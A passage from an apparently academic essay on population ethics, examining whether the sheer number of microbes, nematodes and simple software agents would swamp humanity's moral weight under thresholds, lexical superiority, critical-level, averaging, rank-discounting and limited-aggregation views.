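People who believe consciousness has a sharp threshold sometimes compare it to a phase transition, like water turning to steam. Tomasik replies that even in a phase transition, properties such as density change continuously with temperature, though very steeply. This is wrong about boiling, because at normal pressure water's density falls by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature. Gradual changes in a system's parts can therefore produce a sudden change in the whole, so the fact that brains vary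 by degrees doesn't prove that sentience does. But anyone who relies on the comparison still needs evidence that consciousness also changes suddenly.

The threshold could also be based on a difference in kind. Godfrey-Smith thinks that felt experience depends on the special features of nervous systems, so he regards plants and microbes as not sentient at all, rather than as slightly sentient. This is a better reason to give bacteria zero weight than an arbitrary cutoff on a scale of complexity. But it does not exclude nematodes, which have about 300 neurons each.

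### How a threshold moves the swamping

Suppose we adopt the cutoff of one in a thousand, and suppose a nematode has a millionth of a human's weight if it is sentient. Someone who puts the chance that nematodes are sentient at 0.0009 gives all of them together a weight of zero. If they raise that figure to 0.0011 after a new experiment, the world's 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes have an expected weight of about 5 × 10^11 humans, nearly sixty times the number of people alive. Without the cutoff, the same revision would have raised the nematodes' total weight by about a fifth.

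Any probability cutoff that prevents swamping must produce a jump larger than the weight of all humanity, whatever figures we use. The size of the jump is the number of individuals in the class, multiplied by the cutoff and by the weight each individual would have if sentient. To prevent swamping, the cutoff must exclude some class that would otherwise outweigh humanity. That class's probability of sentience is below the cutoff, so its total weight would be even larger if the probability rose to the cutoff.

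The result also depends on how we group the beings. Suppose a thousand kinds of organism each have an independent 0.0009 chance of being sentient. If we assess each kind separately, all of them fall below the cutoff and we ignore them, even though there is a 59% chance that at least one kind is sentient.

A capacity threshold that excludes one numerous class can still let the next one swamp everything else. If we exclude microbes but are certain that nematodes matter at a weight of one millionth, nematodes outweigh humanity about 53,000 to one. If we raise the threshold to exclude nematodes, soil arthropods outweigh us 1,200 to one at the same weight. If we also exclude mites and springtails, which make up most of the soil arthropods, ants alone still outweigh us. To prevent swamping at that weight, the threshold would have to exclude ants too, but Birch thinks the evidence about some invertebrates,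 including adult insects, is good enough to act on.

Software makes the problem worse because a designer can decide which side of the line an agent falls on. They can run a trillion agents without any obligations to them by leaving out whatever feature the threshold requires, or include the feature and copy the agent to create many that count. Evidence thresholds have a similar weakness, which Birch calls the gaming problem. Behaviours that people treat as signs of sentience become much weaker evidence once an AI system has learned what they are or its designers know them.

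### Vague lines and phased-in weights

Someone defending a threshold can reply that many useful boundaries are vague. Losing one hair never makes a person bald, yet some people are clearly bald. Birch says something similar about evidence, which shades from "thin" to "too thin" with no exact point of change. On this reply, it was a mistake to treat 0.001 as an exact cutoff, and nematodes at 0.0009 and 0.0011 are both borderline cases.

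A vague threshold is less arbitrary than a sharp one, but the total moral weight still rises from zero at one side of the grey area to many times humanity's at the other. The vagueness only spreads that rise over a wider range of estimates.

Phasing in moral weight explicitly spreads the threshold over a range. Godfrey-Smith reports a suggestion from the philosopher Selim Berker, who pointed out that a being can be more or less worthy of consideration. We could then say that the more clearly a being is sentient, the more worthy of consideration its interests are.

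For nematodes, the expected weight could count for nothing at a probability of 0.0005 and in full at 0.0015, phasing in evenly between them. Moving from 0.0009 to 0.0011 would then add about 1.3 × 10^11 human equivalents instead of 5 × 10^11. This smaller jump is still sixteen times the human population. Nematodes would overtake humans at a probability of about 0.000535, less than 4% of the way through the phase-in.

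We could make the curve gentler still and let it approach zero without reaching it, as Tomasik prefers. But then there is no threshold, so every bacterium has some weight, and whether humans come first depends on how steeply weight falls as creatures get simpler.

### Lines that people admit are conventional

A different defence is that a threshold is a rule for making decisions and needn't correspond to anything in nature. The law lets people vote at 18, although nobody thinks they suddenly gain good judgement that day. Godfrey-Smith describes the boundaries of moral consideration as "things we put there", whereas we have to discover the limits of sentience. A boundary can then be reasonable or unreasonable without being true or false. He adds that reasonable people try to treat similar cases alike, so new facts can still give us reason to move a boundary.

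Birch's line works well as a convention because crossing it changes little. Candidate status carries no particular moral weight. It obliges people to discuss which precautions would be proportionate to the risk, and Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to do this with advice from experts. He imagines that scientists might one day find good evidence of sentience in dust mites, and even then we might decide that nothing we could do for them would be proportionate. If nematodes became candidates, the immediate result would be a debate about precautions, and nobody would have to accept that nematodes collectively have sixty times the moral weight of humanity.

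Candidate status avoids the jump at the cutoff because it doesn't involve adding up welfare. But a panel member may eventually ask how much 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes should count against the farmers whose soil they live in, and candidate status doesn't determine the answer. Sebo and Long can answer because they multiply probability by welfare once a being is past the cutoff, but this also produces the jump. They soften it by saying that morality involves more than adding up harms and benefits, and that we may put ourselves first as far as self-care and practical realism require.

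Conventional lines are also easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm. A voting age of 18 is unfair to some sensible 17-year-olds, but they wait at most a year. If nematodes are sentient, excluding them means disregarding 4.4 × 10^20 beings for as long as the line is kept. This objection has less force for microbes at present, because nobody knows what would be better or worse for them, and so nobody is passing up a known way to help. Research could fairly soon show what is better or worse for nematodes and insect larvae, but a convention that excludes them might discourage that research. Birch sees this danger in insect farming, where a company might prefer not to know whether its larvae can suffer. He proposes that anyone who wants to farm sentience candidates or investigation priorities should need a licence, and should pay for welfare research where none exists.

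## Value that does not add without limit

Someone who finds every threshold arbitrary can grant each bacterium some value and still hold that no number of bacteria is worth more than a person. But they have to change how the values of individuals combine. They can rank some goods above any amount of others, or they can keep a single scale for everyone's welfare and replace the plain sum with a different formula.

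### Goods that beat any amount of a lesser good

John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He argued that if people who know two pleasures well would not give up the first for any amount of the second, the first is so much better that quantity hardly matters. The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrates the idea with an unborn soul who can choose to live as the composer Joseph Haydn or as an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music and die at 77. The oyster's only pleasure will be like floating drunk in a warm bath, but it will live as long as the soul likes. McTaggart thought the oyster's life would eventually be better, but many people would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived.

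In *Value Superiority* (2015), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two versions of this idea. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some large enough amount is. If human lives are strongly superior to microbial ones, a single person outweighs any number of microbes. If they are only weakly superior, it might take a trillion people to do so, and enough microbes could then outweigh the eight billion people alive today.

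The superior good also can't include everything that happens to a human, or one person's itch would outweigh every microbe on Earth. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, describes a narrower view, on which no amount of "micro-discomfort" in bacteria is worse than a single case of extreme suffering. On this view, bacterial discomfort could still outweigh all the world's headaches.

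Lexical superiority is a reply only to the small-weight form. It works because microbes lack the superior good, but in the small-chance form they might have it. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 10^-18 to microbes being capable of extreme suffering, which is possible if a simple mind can still hurt badly. The expected number of microbes with that capacity is then 10^12. Their suffering would be of the superior kind, so it would count on the same scale as human agony, and the expected amount would be far greater.

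### A chain from humans to bacteria

A line of creatures could run from humans to bacteria, with each kind having a slightly less good life than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if humans are weakly superior to bacteria, then some kind in the line is weakly superior to the next.

Suppose that ten humans are better than any number of bacteria, and that mice fall between the two. If the ten humans are also better than any number of mice, then humans are weakly superior to mice. If instead some number of mice is at least as good as the ten humans, then those mice are better than any number of bacteria, so mice are weakly superior to bacteria. The same reasoning applies however many kinds we add to the line. If the line is long enough that neighbouring kinds are almost identical, some number of one kind must still be better than any number of the next, which is hard to believe.

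Strong superiority can hold without such a sharp break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, which we can call humans, mice and microbes. The first unit of each is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further unit of a good adds half as much as the one before.

| | One | Two | Three | Never reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Mice | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
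| Microbes | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

In this example, one human is better than any number of microbes. Yet three mice are better than one human, and three microbes are better than one mouse, so no kind is strongly superior to the next. Weak breaks remain, since two humans are better than any number of mice, and two mice are better than any number of microbes. The same construction works for bads. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses it to defend the view that extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild discomfort, even if each pain can be outweighed by enough of a slightly milder one.

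The example violates a condition called independence, under which one thing is at least as good as another if and only if replacing the second with the first never makes a larger whole worse. Three microbes are better than one mouse, but replacing each of three mice with three microbes lowers the total value from 5.25 to just under 4.

If we keep independence, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose a thousand microbes are at least as good as one human. We can then replace any number of humans one at a time, with a thousand microbes for each, and never make things worse, so no number of humans is better than every number of microbes. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, shows that a weaker version of independence is enough for this result. Anyone who accepts independence and ranks humans above any number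 of bacteria must therefore also accept that, somewhere in the line from humans to bacteria, a single creature of one kind is better than any number of the next. If we drop independence, the value of adding a creature depends on what else exists.

### Nolt's argument from evolution

The philosopher John Nolt made a related argument in 2017, aimed at biocentrists who think each bacterium has a good of its own. He grants that human welfare is vastly greater than a bacterium's, but argues that if it were infinitely greater, caring about individual bacteria would be pointless. He argues from evolutionary history, and from the relation between infinity and incommensurability, that no two living things differ infinitely in welfare. It follows that some very large number of bacteria have no less welfare in total than one human.

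Every human descends from single-celled organisms through an unbroken line in which each creature closely resembled its parent. If no creature in the line had infinitely more welfare than its parent, then a human has only finitely more than the first cell. The increases can be tiny, since an average gain of 46 parts in a trillion per generation is enough to turn a welfare of 10^-20 into a welfare of 1 over a trillion generations.

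A defender of superiority can accept all of this about amounts of welfare but deny that value rises in step with total welfare. In the table above, every good has a finite value, yet one human is better than any number of microbes. Without the assumption that value rises in step with welfare, Nolt's conclusion about total welfare doesn't show that enough bacteria are as valuable as a person.

The defender could also say that some neighbours in the chain can't be ranked against each other, but this helps less than it seems to. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that even then, there must be a point in the chain where no number of one kind is better than a certain number of the kind before it.

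The remaining option is to accept the break and explain why it falls where it does. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this is harder if the goods are pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, and easier if welfare includes things like knowledge or achievement. In the line from bacteria to humans, the break might come with the first creature that felt anything. But if nematodes feel something, they are on our side of the break, and there are 4.4 × 10^20 of them to add up. If the break comes with rational reflection, enough of our ancestors who were barely capable of it would be better than any number of their parents who fell just short.

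### Averages and critical levels

If the same number of individuals will exist whatever we do, the average view gives the same ranking of options as the total view, so it doesn't change whom we should help. The critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from each individual's welfare before adding, doesn't change this either, because the total subtracted is the same for every option.

The formulas differ when a choice affects how many beings exist. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write the critical-level view as

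value = total welfare − critical level × number of individuals

With a positive critical level, a life barely worth living makes the world worse, so adding many such lives no longer leads to the repugnant conclusion. Suppose the level is 0.1 on a scale where a typical human has a welfare of 1 and a microbe has 10^-18. Each microbe then counts as about −0.1, and 10^30 of them make the world worse by 10^29. Eight billion humans add only 7.2 × 10^9. The microbes still determine nearly all of the total, but they now make it negative, so a lifeless planet would be far better than ours.

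A lower critical level helps only if it is within 8 × 10^-21 of a microbe's welfare. Otherwise the microbes' total, whether positive or negative, outweighs humanity's.

This view subtracts the same amount for a short life as for a long one, so how fast bacteria reproduce also matters, unlike on the total view. Whitman and colleagues estimated that 1.7 × 10^30 new cells are produced each year, so each year's bacteria would count as −1.7 × 10^29.

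Giving microbes a tiny weight does not stop them from swamping everything else here either. At a critical level of 0.1, a microbe counts as −0.1 whether its welfare is 10^-18 or 10^-40. Only the chance that it has any welfare at all affects the result. If that chance is above 7 × 10^-20, the expected total for microbes is negative and larger in magnitude than humanity's positive total.

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, describe the general problem, which Gustaf Arrhenius named the Very Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level is positive, then for any population of terrible lives, some population of lives worth living counts as worse. For example, eight billion people in agony, with a welfare of −10 each, would have a total welfare of about −8 × 10^10. A planet of mildly contented microbes would be more than a billion billion times worse.

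### When the microbes are already there

The average view favors microbes more than a critical level of 0.1 does, because microbes lower the average, and a newcomer adds value if its welfare is above the average. When the existing population is enormous, one more being hardly changes its size, so each newcomer contributes in proportion to how far its welfare is above or below the average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view therefore approaches a critical-level view as the background population grows, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare. The background population is everyone whose existence and welfare do not depend on the choice.

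If the background is mostly microbes with a welfare of 10^-18, the critical level is about 10^-18. New microbes at that level add nothing, but those with a welfare of 2 × 10^-18 would each add 10^-18, so 10^18 of them would be worth as much as a new human.

Variable-value views behave like the total view in small populations and like the average view in large ones. According to *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Thomas Hurka named these views in 1983 and was probably the first to propose one in response to the repugnant conclusion, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed another version in 1989. The usual formula multiplies average welfare by a factor that grows with the population but never exceeds some limit, so adding lives that are barely worth living has only a limited effect. The paper's analysis covers only humans, because it is "far from evident" how to include animals.

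Including microbes undoes what the formula was meant to achieve. Suppose the factor is n × 10^11 / (n + 10^11), where n is the size of the population, so that it is close to n at first and never exceeds 10^11. We can create either ten billion people with a welfare of 1 or ten trillion with a welfare of 0.01. If no one else exists, the smaller population is worth 9.1 × 10^9 and the larger one 9.9 × 10^8, so the smaller one is much better. Now suppose 10^30 microbes exist whichever population we create. The factor is then almost exactly 10^11 in both cases, so only the average matters to the comparison. The larger population raises the average ten times as much, so it becomes the better choice.

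The microbes in this example gain and lose nothing, yet their presence reverses the ranking. Tarsney and Thomas use the name Repugnant Addition for the result that, given the right background population, adding a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than adding a smaller one with wonderful lives. They find this nearly as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

The background can also change how much we should sacrifice for the future. In one example, 10^10 people are alive with an average welfare of 1, and there is an even chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the existence of another 10^17 people with a welfare of 2. If there are no other beings, a one-in-a-billion cut in that risk is worth about two billionths of the present generation's welfare on the average view. If the background contains 10^20 animals with an average welfare of zero, the same cut is worth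 2% of the present generation's welfare.

The background population also includes the dead. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If bacteria had divided at their present rate for 3.5 billion years, about 6 × 10^39 of them would have lived. It is odd that the welfare of ancient bacteria affects whether we ought to create more people today, so a defender of averaging may want to average over the future only.

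Tarsney and Thomas object that people who did this would work against each other. In their example, an earlier agent adds either one person at 0, who will be gone before a later agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live alongside whoever the later agent adds. The later agent then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the earlier agent adds the person at 0, the later agent will add the one person at 6, since no one else will be alive to affect the average, and the overall average will be 3. If the earlier agent adds the person at −1, the later agent will add the three people at 5, because that makes the average 3.5 instead of 2.5. The earlier agent therefore adds the person at −1, although both agents would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three people at 5 to this outcome.

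Newer theories try to limit how much their judgments depend on beings that a choice doesn't affect. *The Saturation View*, a draft of one such theory, claims that this dependence is milder than in rival theories, but concedes that it has difficulty with worlds that contain a great deal of bad.

### Giving the most weight to the worst-off

Asheim and Zuber rank everyone from the worst-off to the best-off and give each rank a smaller weight than the one below it. Leaving out two refinements, a critical level and a function that converts welfare into value, their formula is

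value = β × w₁ + β² × w₂ + β³ × w₃ + …

where w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off individual, w₂ that of the next, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The weights shrink fast enough that their sum has a limit. If β is 1 − 10^-10, all the weights together never exceed ten billion, however large the population. Eight billion humans with a welfare of 1 are then worth 5.5 × 10^9, while a planet with only microbes is worth at most 10^-8. Someone choosing which of these two worlds to create should choose the human one, however many microbes the other could hold.

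In a world with both microbes and humans, the microbes are worse off than nearly every human, so they fill the lowest 10^30 ranks. The lowest-ranked human above them then has a weight of β^(10^30), a decimal point followed by more than forty billion billion zeros. In practice, a tiny benefit to the worst-off microbes would be better than any benefit we could give to people.

No choice of β can put humans ahead. Every microbe ranks below these humans and so gets more weight per unit of welfare. On the total view, microbes with a welfare of 10^-18 already outweigh humanity 125 to 1, and rank-discounting can only increase that ratio. For the lowest-ranked human to get even half the weight of the lowest-ranked microbe, β would have to be within 7 × 10^-31 of 1, and the formula would then barely differ from a plain sum.

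The exceptions are people whose lives contain more bad than good, who keep almost their full weight because they rank below every contented microbe. Raising such a person's welfare from −5 to −4 would count for a lot, while raising someone else's from 1 to 2 would count for nothing.

Asheim and Zuber's later paper, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), presents their formula as a middle way between two tyrannies. In one, the interests of a single worst-off person determine the verdict, and in the other, those of an unlimited number of better-off people do. With 10^30 microbes at the bottom of the ranking, the formula moves close to the first tyranny. Tarsney and Thomas show that this happens with any sufficiently large background population. They also consider weights that fall towards a positive number instead of zero. This would keep the weight of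 human interests from vanishing, but the formula then approaches the total view as the background population grows.

The next table compares a world of eight billion humans with the same world plus 10^30 microbes, each with a welfare of 10^-18. We assume no one else ever exists. Values in different rows are on different scales.

| View | Humans only | Humans and microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 × 10^9 | 10^12 |
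| Average | 1 | 10^-18 |
| Critical level of 0.1 | 7.2 × 10^9 | −10^29 |
| Variable value, limit of 10^11 | 7.4 × 10^9 | 10^-7 |
| Rank-discounted, β = 1 − 10^-10 | 5.5 × 10^9 | 10^-8 |

On every view except the total view, adding the microbes removes all or nearly all of the world's value, even though each microbe has a life slightly worth living and no human is worse off.

We could avoid this by counting a microbe as much less than one individual. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a similar suggestion from Kagan, that a mouse might count as a fiftieth of an individual. Suppose a microbe whose life goes well counts as 10^-18 of an individual with a welfare of 1. It then no longer lowers the average or falls below the critical level. But together the microbes now count as 10^12 individuals as well off as we are, and again outweigh humanity 125 to 1.

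### A separate ceiling for each kind

These formulas run into trouble because they put humans and microbes into one population. Someone could instead give each kind of being its own total, with its own ceiling, and add up the totals. The number of microbes would then have no effect on the value of a human life.

For example, suppose any kind can count for at most as much as a trillion of its members would on the total view, using the same sort of factor as before with a limit of 10^12. Eight billion humans are far below that limit, so they count almost fully. The 10^30 microbes count as a trillion, and at a weight of 10^-18 each, they are worth a millionth of one person in total. The limit has the same effect if microbes instead have a 10^-18 chance of full human weight. Their total in that case is at most 10^12, so its expected value is at most a millionth of a person.

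One drawback of putting a ceiling on the total value of each kind of being is that almost nothing that happens to microbes would matter much. If a disaster killed 99.9% of them, the remaining 10^27 would still be far more than it takes to bring their total value close to the ceiling. The loss would be about a thousandth of the loss if the only microbe in the world died. If the ceiling also applies to suffering, then once enough microbes are suffering, adding a trillion times as many makes things hardly any worse. If it applies only to good things, the suffering of microbes can still swamp everything else.

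The total also depends on how we divide beings into kinds. Counted as one kind, all microbes together are worth a millionth of a person. If we divided them into a trillion species, each with enough members to come close to its own ceiling, they would be worth a million people. A software designer could likewise raise the total for simple agents by releasing many slightly different programs instead of many copies of one. A defender of this view needs a reason to count all microbes as one kind other than that it keeps their total low.

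Giving each kind its own ceiling does not escape the sequence argument either. If the total value of every kind is capped at that of a trillion members, then a hundred trillion humans are better than any number of creatures with 99% of our welfare. This is a break between neighbouring kinds in the sequence, though a mild one, because it takes so many humans to reach it.

The same ceiling would apply to humans if we were compared with beings that had far more welfare. A being with two trillion times our welfare would be worth more than any number of humans, so we would have to save it even if everyone who would ever live died as a result. In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) uses imaginary species like this to argue against the claim that small benefits to many can never outweigh a much larger benefit to one. He thinks we should save the humans instead if there are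 enough of them. A defender of the ceiling could agree and remove it for humans, but would then have to explain why it should still apply to microbes.

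## Claims too small to compete: limited aggregation

Averages, ceilings and critical levels all change how much value a world of microbes adds up to. Some philosophers don't change the sum but deny that it settles what we ought to do. They instead compare the claims that individuals have on whoever is choosing, one individual at a time.

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can't free him without interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks they should free him straight away, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football.

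Alastair Norcross disagrees. In a 1997 paper, he argued that killing an innocent person is permissible if it prevents enough headaches. *Outline of a taxonomy of approaches to aggregation* reports that he finds the principle behind this "not particularly unpalatable" and thinks most people already accept something close to it.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, describes an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over saving a young adult's life, but that preventing one-day headaches should not, however many there were. Another 31% thought that neither could outweigh a life, and 4% thought that both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is not representative.

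### Voorhoeve's rule and the bacteria

Limited aggregation is the majority position in that survey. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) defends it with a five-step rule.

1. Every individual whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more its owner would gain, and the worse off its owner would be without help.
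4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose we can save either one young adult or all 10^30 bacteria, each with a moral weight of 10^-18. On the total view, we should save the bacteria, because together they weigh 10^12 times as much as the young adult. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the bacteria lose at step 4. The young adult stands to gain nearly a whole human life, while no bacterium can gain more than 10^-18 of one. If a mild headache spoils a tenth of one day in an eighty-year life, it takes away about 3 × 10^-6 of that life. A bacterium's claim is therefore about three trillion times weaker than a claim the rule excludes. Step 3 strengthens the bacteria's claims because they are so badly off, but even if it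 made each claim a trillion times stronger, each would still be weaker than the claim to avoid the headache. The result would be the same with 10^60 bacteria, since their number enters only at step 5.

The rule protects much smaller human interests too. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A bacterium's claim then doesn't count against any human interest worth more than about three millionths of a second of life.

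Voorhoeve explains why weak claims drop out by asking us to imagine having the weaker claim ourselves, and caring about ourselves as much as morality permits and about strangers as little as it permits. The claim is relevant if we could then put it before the stranger's. For example, a man about to become paraplegic may use his only medicine on himself even if it would save a stranger's life, but a man about to get a headache may not.

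This test is hard to apply to a bacterium, which has no duties to strangers. Even if we imagine that it does, we have to decide whether it would be giving up almost nothing or everything it has. A ninety-year-old may presumably keep the medicine she needs, even though a child would gain eighty more years from it. If she may keep it because her life is all she has, the same reason applies to the bacterium.

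Unlike lexical superiority, limited aggregation creates no sharp break in a chain of creatures from humans to bacteria, but it does produce a cycle. Suppose each kind has a thousandth of the welfare of the kind before, so that six steps lead from 1 to 10^-18. Neighbouring kinds are always relevant to each other, so enough of one kind can always outweigh one creature of the kind above. On this view, we should save 2,000 of the second kind rather than one human, four million of the third kind rather than those 2,000, and so on down to the bacteria, yet we should save the human rather than the bacteria.

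This would be a serious problem for a ranking of outcomes, because "better than" is not supposed to form cycles. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, thinks it matters much less for a view about whom to save. Even utilitarians can face such cycles if, for example, one candidate for a prize would be especially upset to lose to a particular rival.

### A species with far more to lose than ours

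Lohmar sets out an argument for always putting human lives first, then criticizes it. The most we could benefit a creature depends on its welfare range, so if that range is tiny compared with ours, even the greatest benefit we could give it is tiny compared with saving a human life. No number of benefits can outweigh a benefit to someone else if each is tiny compared with it. Therefore, no number of such creatures can outweigh one human life.

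Lohmar rejects the premise that comparatively tiny benefits can never together outweigh a much larger one. Imagine a species whose members can each gain a million times as much as a human can. Any benefit to a human is tiny compared with saving the life of one member of this species, so the premise implies that we should save one member rather than any number of humans. If we could save either one member or a billion humans, we would have to let the humans die, even though they would gain a thousand times as much in total.

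This objection assumes very little. Someone could accept it and still save one member of the superior species rather than a million humans, or hold that each unit of its welfare matters more than a unit of ours. It also avoids a doubt about Nozick's utility monster, which is that a utilitarian can accept that the monster comes first because it gains more than all of us together. And although we have an interest in ranking above insects, we have little self-interest in how we rank against a superior species, because we know of none.

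The obvious response is that human benefits are large in themselves, and only benefits above some fixed size count against a life. Lohmar finds this suspiciously convenient, since members of the superior species would presumably set the cutoff above anything a human can gain, and we have no good reason to think our cutoff is the right one. Someone could instead claim that human goods are infinitely greater than an insect's, while the superior species' goods are only finitely greater than ours. Lohmar doubts this too, and asks whether we would accept absolute priority for that species if its goods were infinitely greater than ours.

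### Fairness and empathy

Lohmar also gives two arguments for the opposite view, that enough small creatures can outweigh a human life. One is that we treat the members of a species unfairly if we would never give them benefits that are large for each of them, however enormous the total. Someone who always puts human lives first would never give such benefits, because the money could nearly always go to a charity that saves lives. On their view, they shouldn't even spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of the room if they expect enough such minutes to add up to something that would help a human a great deal.

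He compares this with medical priorities. People disagree about whether it would be unfair to save a healthy person rather than a disabled person who would have less welfare. But it would certainly be unfair to save one healthy person no matter how many disabled people we could save instead. People with headaches can't complain of the same unfairness when we save a life instead of treating them.

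The argument from empathy starts from the creature's point of view. A small animal's joys may be short and faint, but they are the best it can have, and its life is all it has. Lohmar thinks it is arrogant to treat its greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

Both arguments suggest measuring a benefit relative to the most its beneficiary could ever have. By that measure, sparing a human a headache is still a trivial benefit, but saving a bee's life is not. But using relative size alone would require us to save one bee rather than spare every human a headache, even if preventing a single headache did as much good as saving the bee. Lohmar therefore proposes that a benefit is relevant if it is large enough compared with the competing benefit in either absolute or relative size. The table shows whether, under his proposal, enough of the smaller benefits could outweigh the larger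 one. The last row applies the proposal to bacteria.

| Choice | Absolute size only | Relative size only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many headaches against one human life | No | No | No |
| Many headaches against one bee's life | Yes | No | Yes |
| Many human lives against one life of the superior species | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many bacteria's lives against one human life | No | Yes | Yes |

### What the proposal does for bacteria

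Survival is the most a bacterium can gain, so its claim to survive is as large as possible relative to its own range. Under Lohmar's proposal, this makes the claim relevant to a human life, so the numbers count. Relative size settles only whether a claim counts, so each bacterium still adds just 10^-18 of a human life, and it takes 10^18 of them to match one. About that many live in two million cubic metres of surface seawater, enough to fill 800 Olympic swimming pools. All 10^30 bacteria together outweigh humanity by as much as they do on the total view. Smaller gains, such as a little more sugar, still don't count against a human life because they are small even for a bacterium.

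Someone could restrict the relative test to creatures above a minimum welfare range, so that it helps bees and not bacteria. This minimum would be a threshold like those people already use to exclude microbes. Lohmar's objection would apply to it too, because the superior species could choose a minimum that excluded us.

A better restriction is to apply the argument from empathy only to individuals that feel something. We can try to take up a bacterium's point of view if it has feelings, however faint, but it has no point of view if it only swims towards sugar. Lohmar allows the perspective to be hypothetical, so we ask which attitude would suit an individual with that much to gain and lose, even if it can't think about such things. But we could ask the same about a thermostat, which can achieve nothing more than keeping the room at 20 degrees. This matters for the thermostat's sake only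 if it has a welfare, which is what is in dispute. Empathy therefore gives no independent support to the claims of an agent that feels nothing.

The argument from fairness requires only that we could benefit a group that we always pass over, even if its members have no point of view. Someone who thinks that unfeeling agents have welfare can therefore use it. But the comparison with disabled people is much weaker for these agents, because disabled people can suffer from our neglect and object to it.

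Applying the relative test only to beings that feel is therefore a principled way to accept Lohmar's proposal for bees without extending it to unfeeling bacteria or programs. This answers the small-weight form on an agency-based view. It does not stop the claims of 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes from swamping everything else if nematodes feel anything, nor does it stop those of bacteria in the small-chance form.

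### Groups with claims of different strengths

Voorhoeve's rule works best when all the claims on one side are equally strong. Most choices that affect microbes also affect people, some a lot and others very little. Tomlin argues that the rule fails in such mixed cases.

Suppose a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one, and a severe one to death, but a mild one is not relevant to death. In each relevant pair, ten of the lesser harms outweigh one of the greater. A lifeboat crew is therefore heading for 100 people who face mild impairment rather than ten who face severe impairment. Then they learn that one of the 100 is dying. The death is now the strongest claim, so the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew would then have to turn around, abandoning the 100 because one of them turned out to be in greater need.

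We could avoid this by comparing each claim only with those on the other side. Suppose we must choose between saving one person from death and ten from severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Now add one person facing mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one mild claim is compared only with severe impairments, so it counts and may tip the choice toward the dying person, while the billion are compared with a death and so don't count. Tomlin tried two further versions and found that each could also make a group lose because someone had joined it. He was prepared to accept the rule before he found these cases, but has since given it up.

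In *Always Aggregate*, Horton (2018) extends the argument into a dilemma for every form of limited aggregation, and concludes that we should add claims of every size. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates the dilemma with two hospital wards. Ward A has a dying man, and ward B has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Losing a finger is too minor to count against a death, so we treat ward A. Then 100 people who will each lose a limb join ward A, and five join ward B. On some versions of the view, the five limbs outweigh the man's death, which makes the fingers relevant, and the fingers outweigh the 100 limbs. We would then switch to ward B, even though ward A gained twenty times as many patients losing a limb.

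Versions that avoid this switch have another odd result. Five people losing limbs outweigh a dying man, and 1,000 people losing fingers outweigh 100 people facing paraplegia. But if we combine the two choices into one, the dying man and the 100 people facing paraplegia outweigh the other two groups together.

Hart agrees that the switch to ward B would be fatal to a theory but thinks a defender can accept the merging result. Claims can interact, just as two bookends are worth more together than apart and a football team can beat opponents who are each better players. He proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. After the merger, the lost limbs and some of the paraplegia cases cancel out, which leaves nothing to outweigh the death, so the fingers no longer count.

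What we treat as a single decision then matters a great deal. Horton imagines someone facing two pairs of buttons, who would save different people depending on whether their arms were long enough to press a button in each pair at once. Hart replies that arm length is irrelevant, and that two choices form one decision only if choosing in one restricts what we can do in the other. This is reasonable, but it means that whether a microbe's claim counts can depend on which other claims are in the same decision.

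### Small risks and the chance of sentience

In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that ordinary attitudes to risk commit us to accepting a death to prevent enough headaches. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. It is also better for people to run risks that small than for a great many to suffer headaches, as anyone who drives to the pharmacy for aspirin seems to accept. So one death is better than a large enough number of headaches.

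Horton later developed a similar argument, which Wu reconstructs in *Aggregation and Reductio* using a long corridor of buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in an enormous lottery in which the holder of the drawn ticket dies. Pressing any single button seems fine, but pressing all of them cures a vast number of headaches and is certain to kill one person, a trade that limited aggregation forbids.

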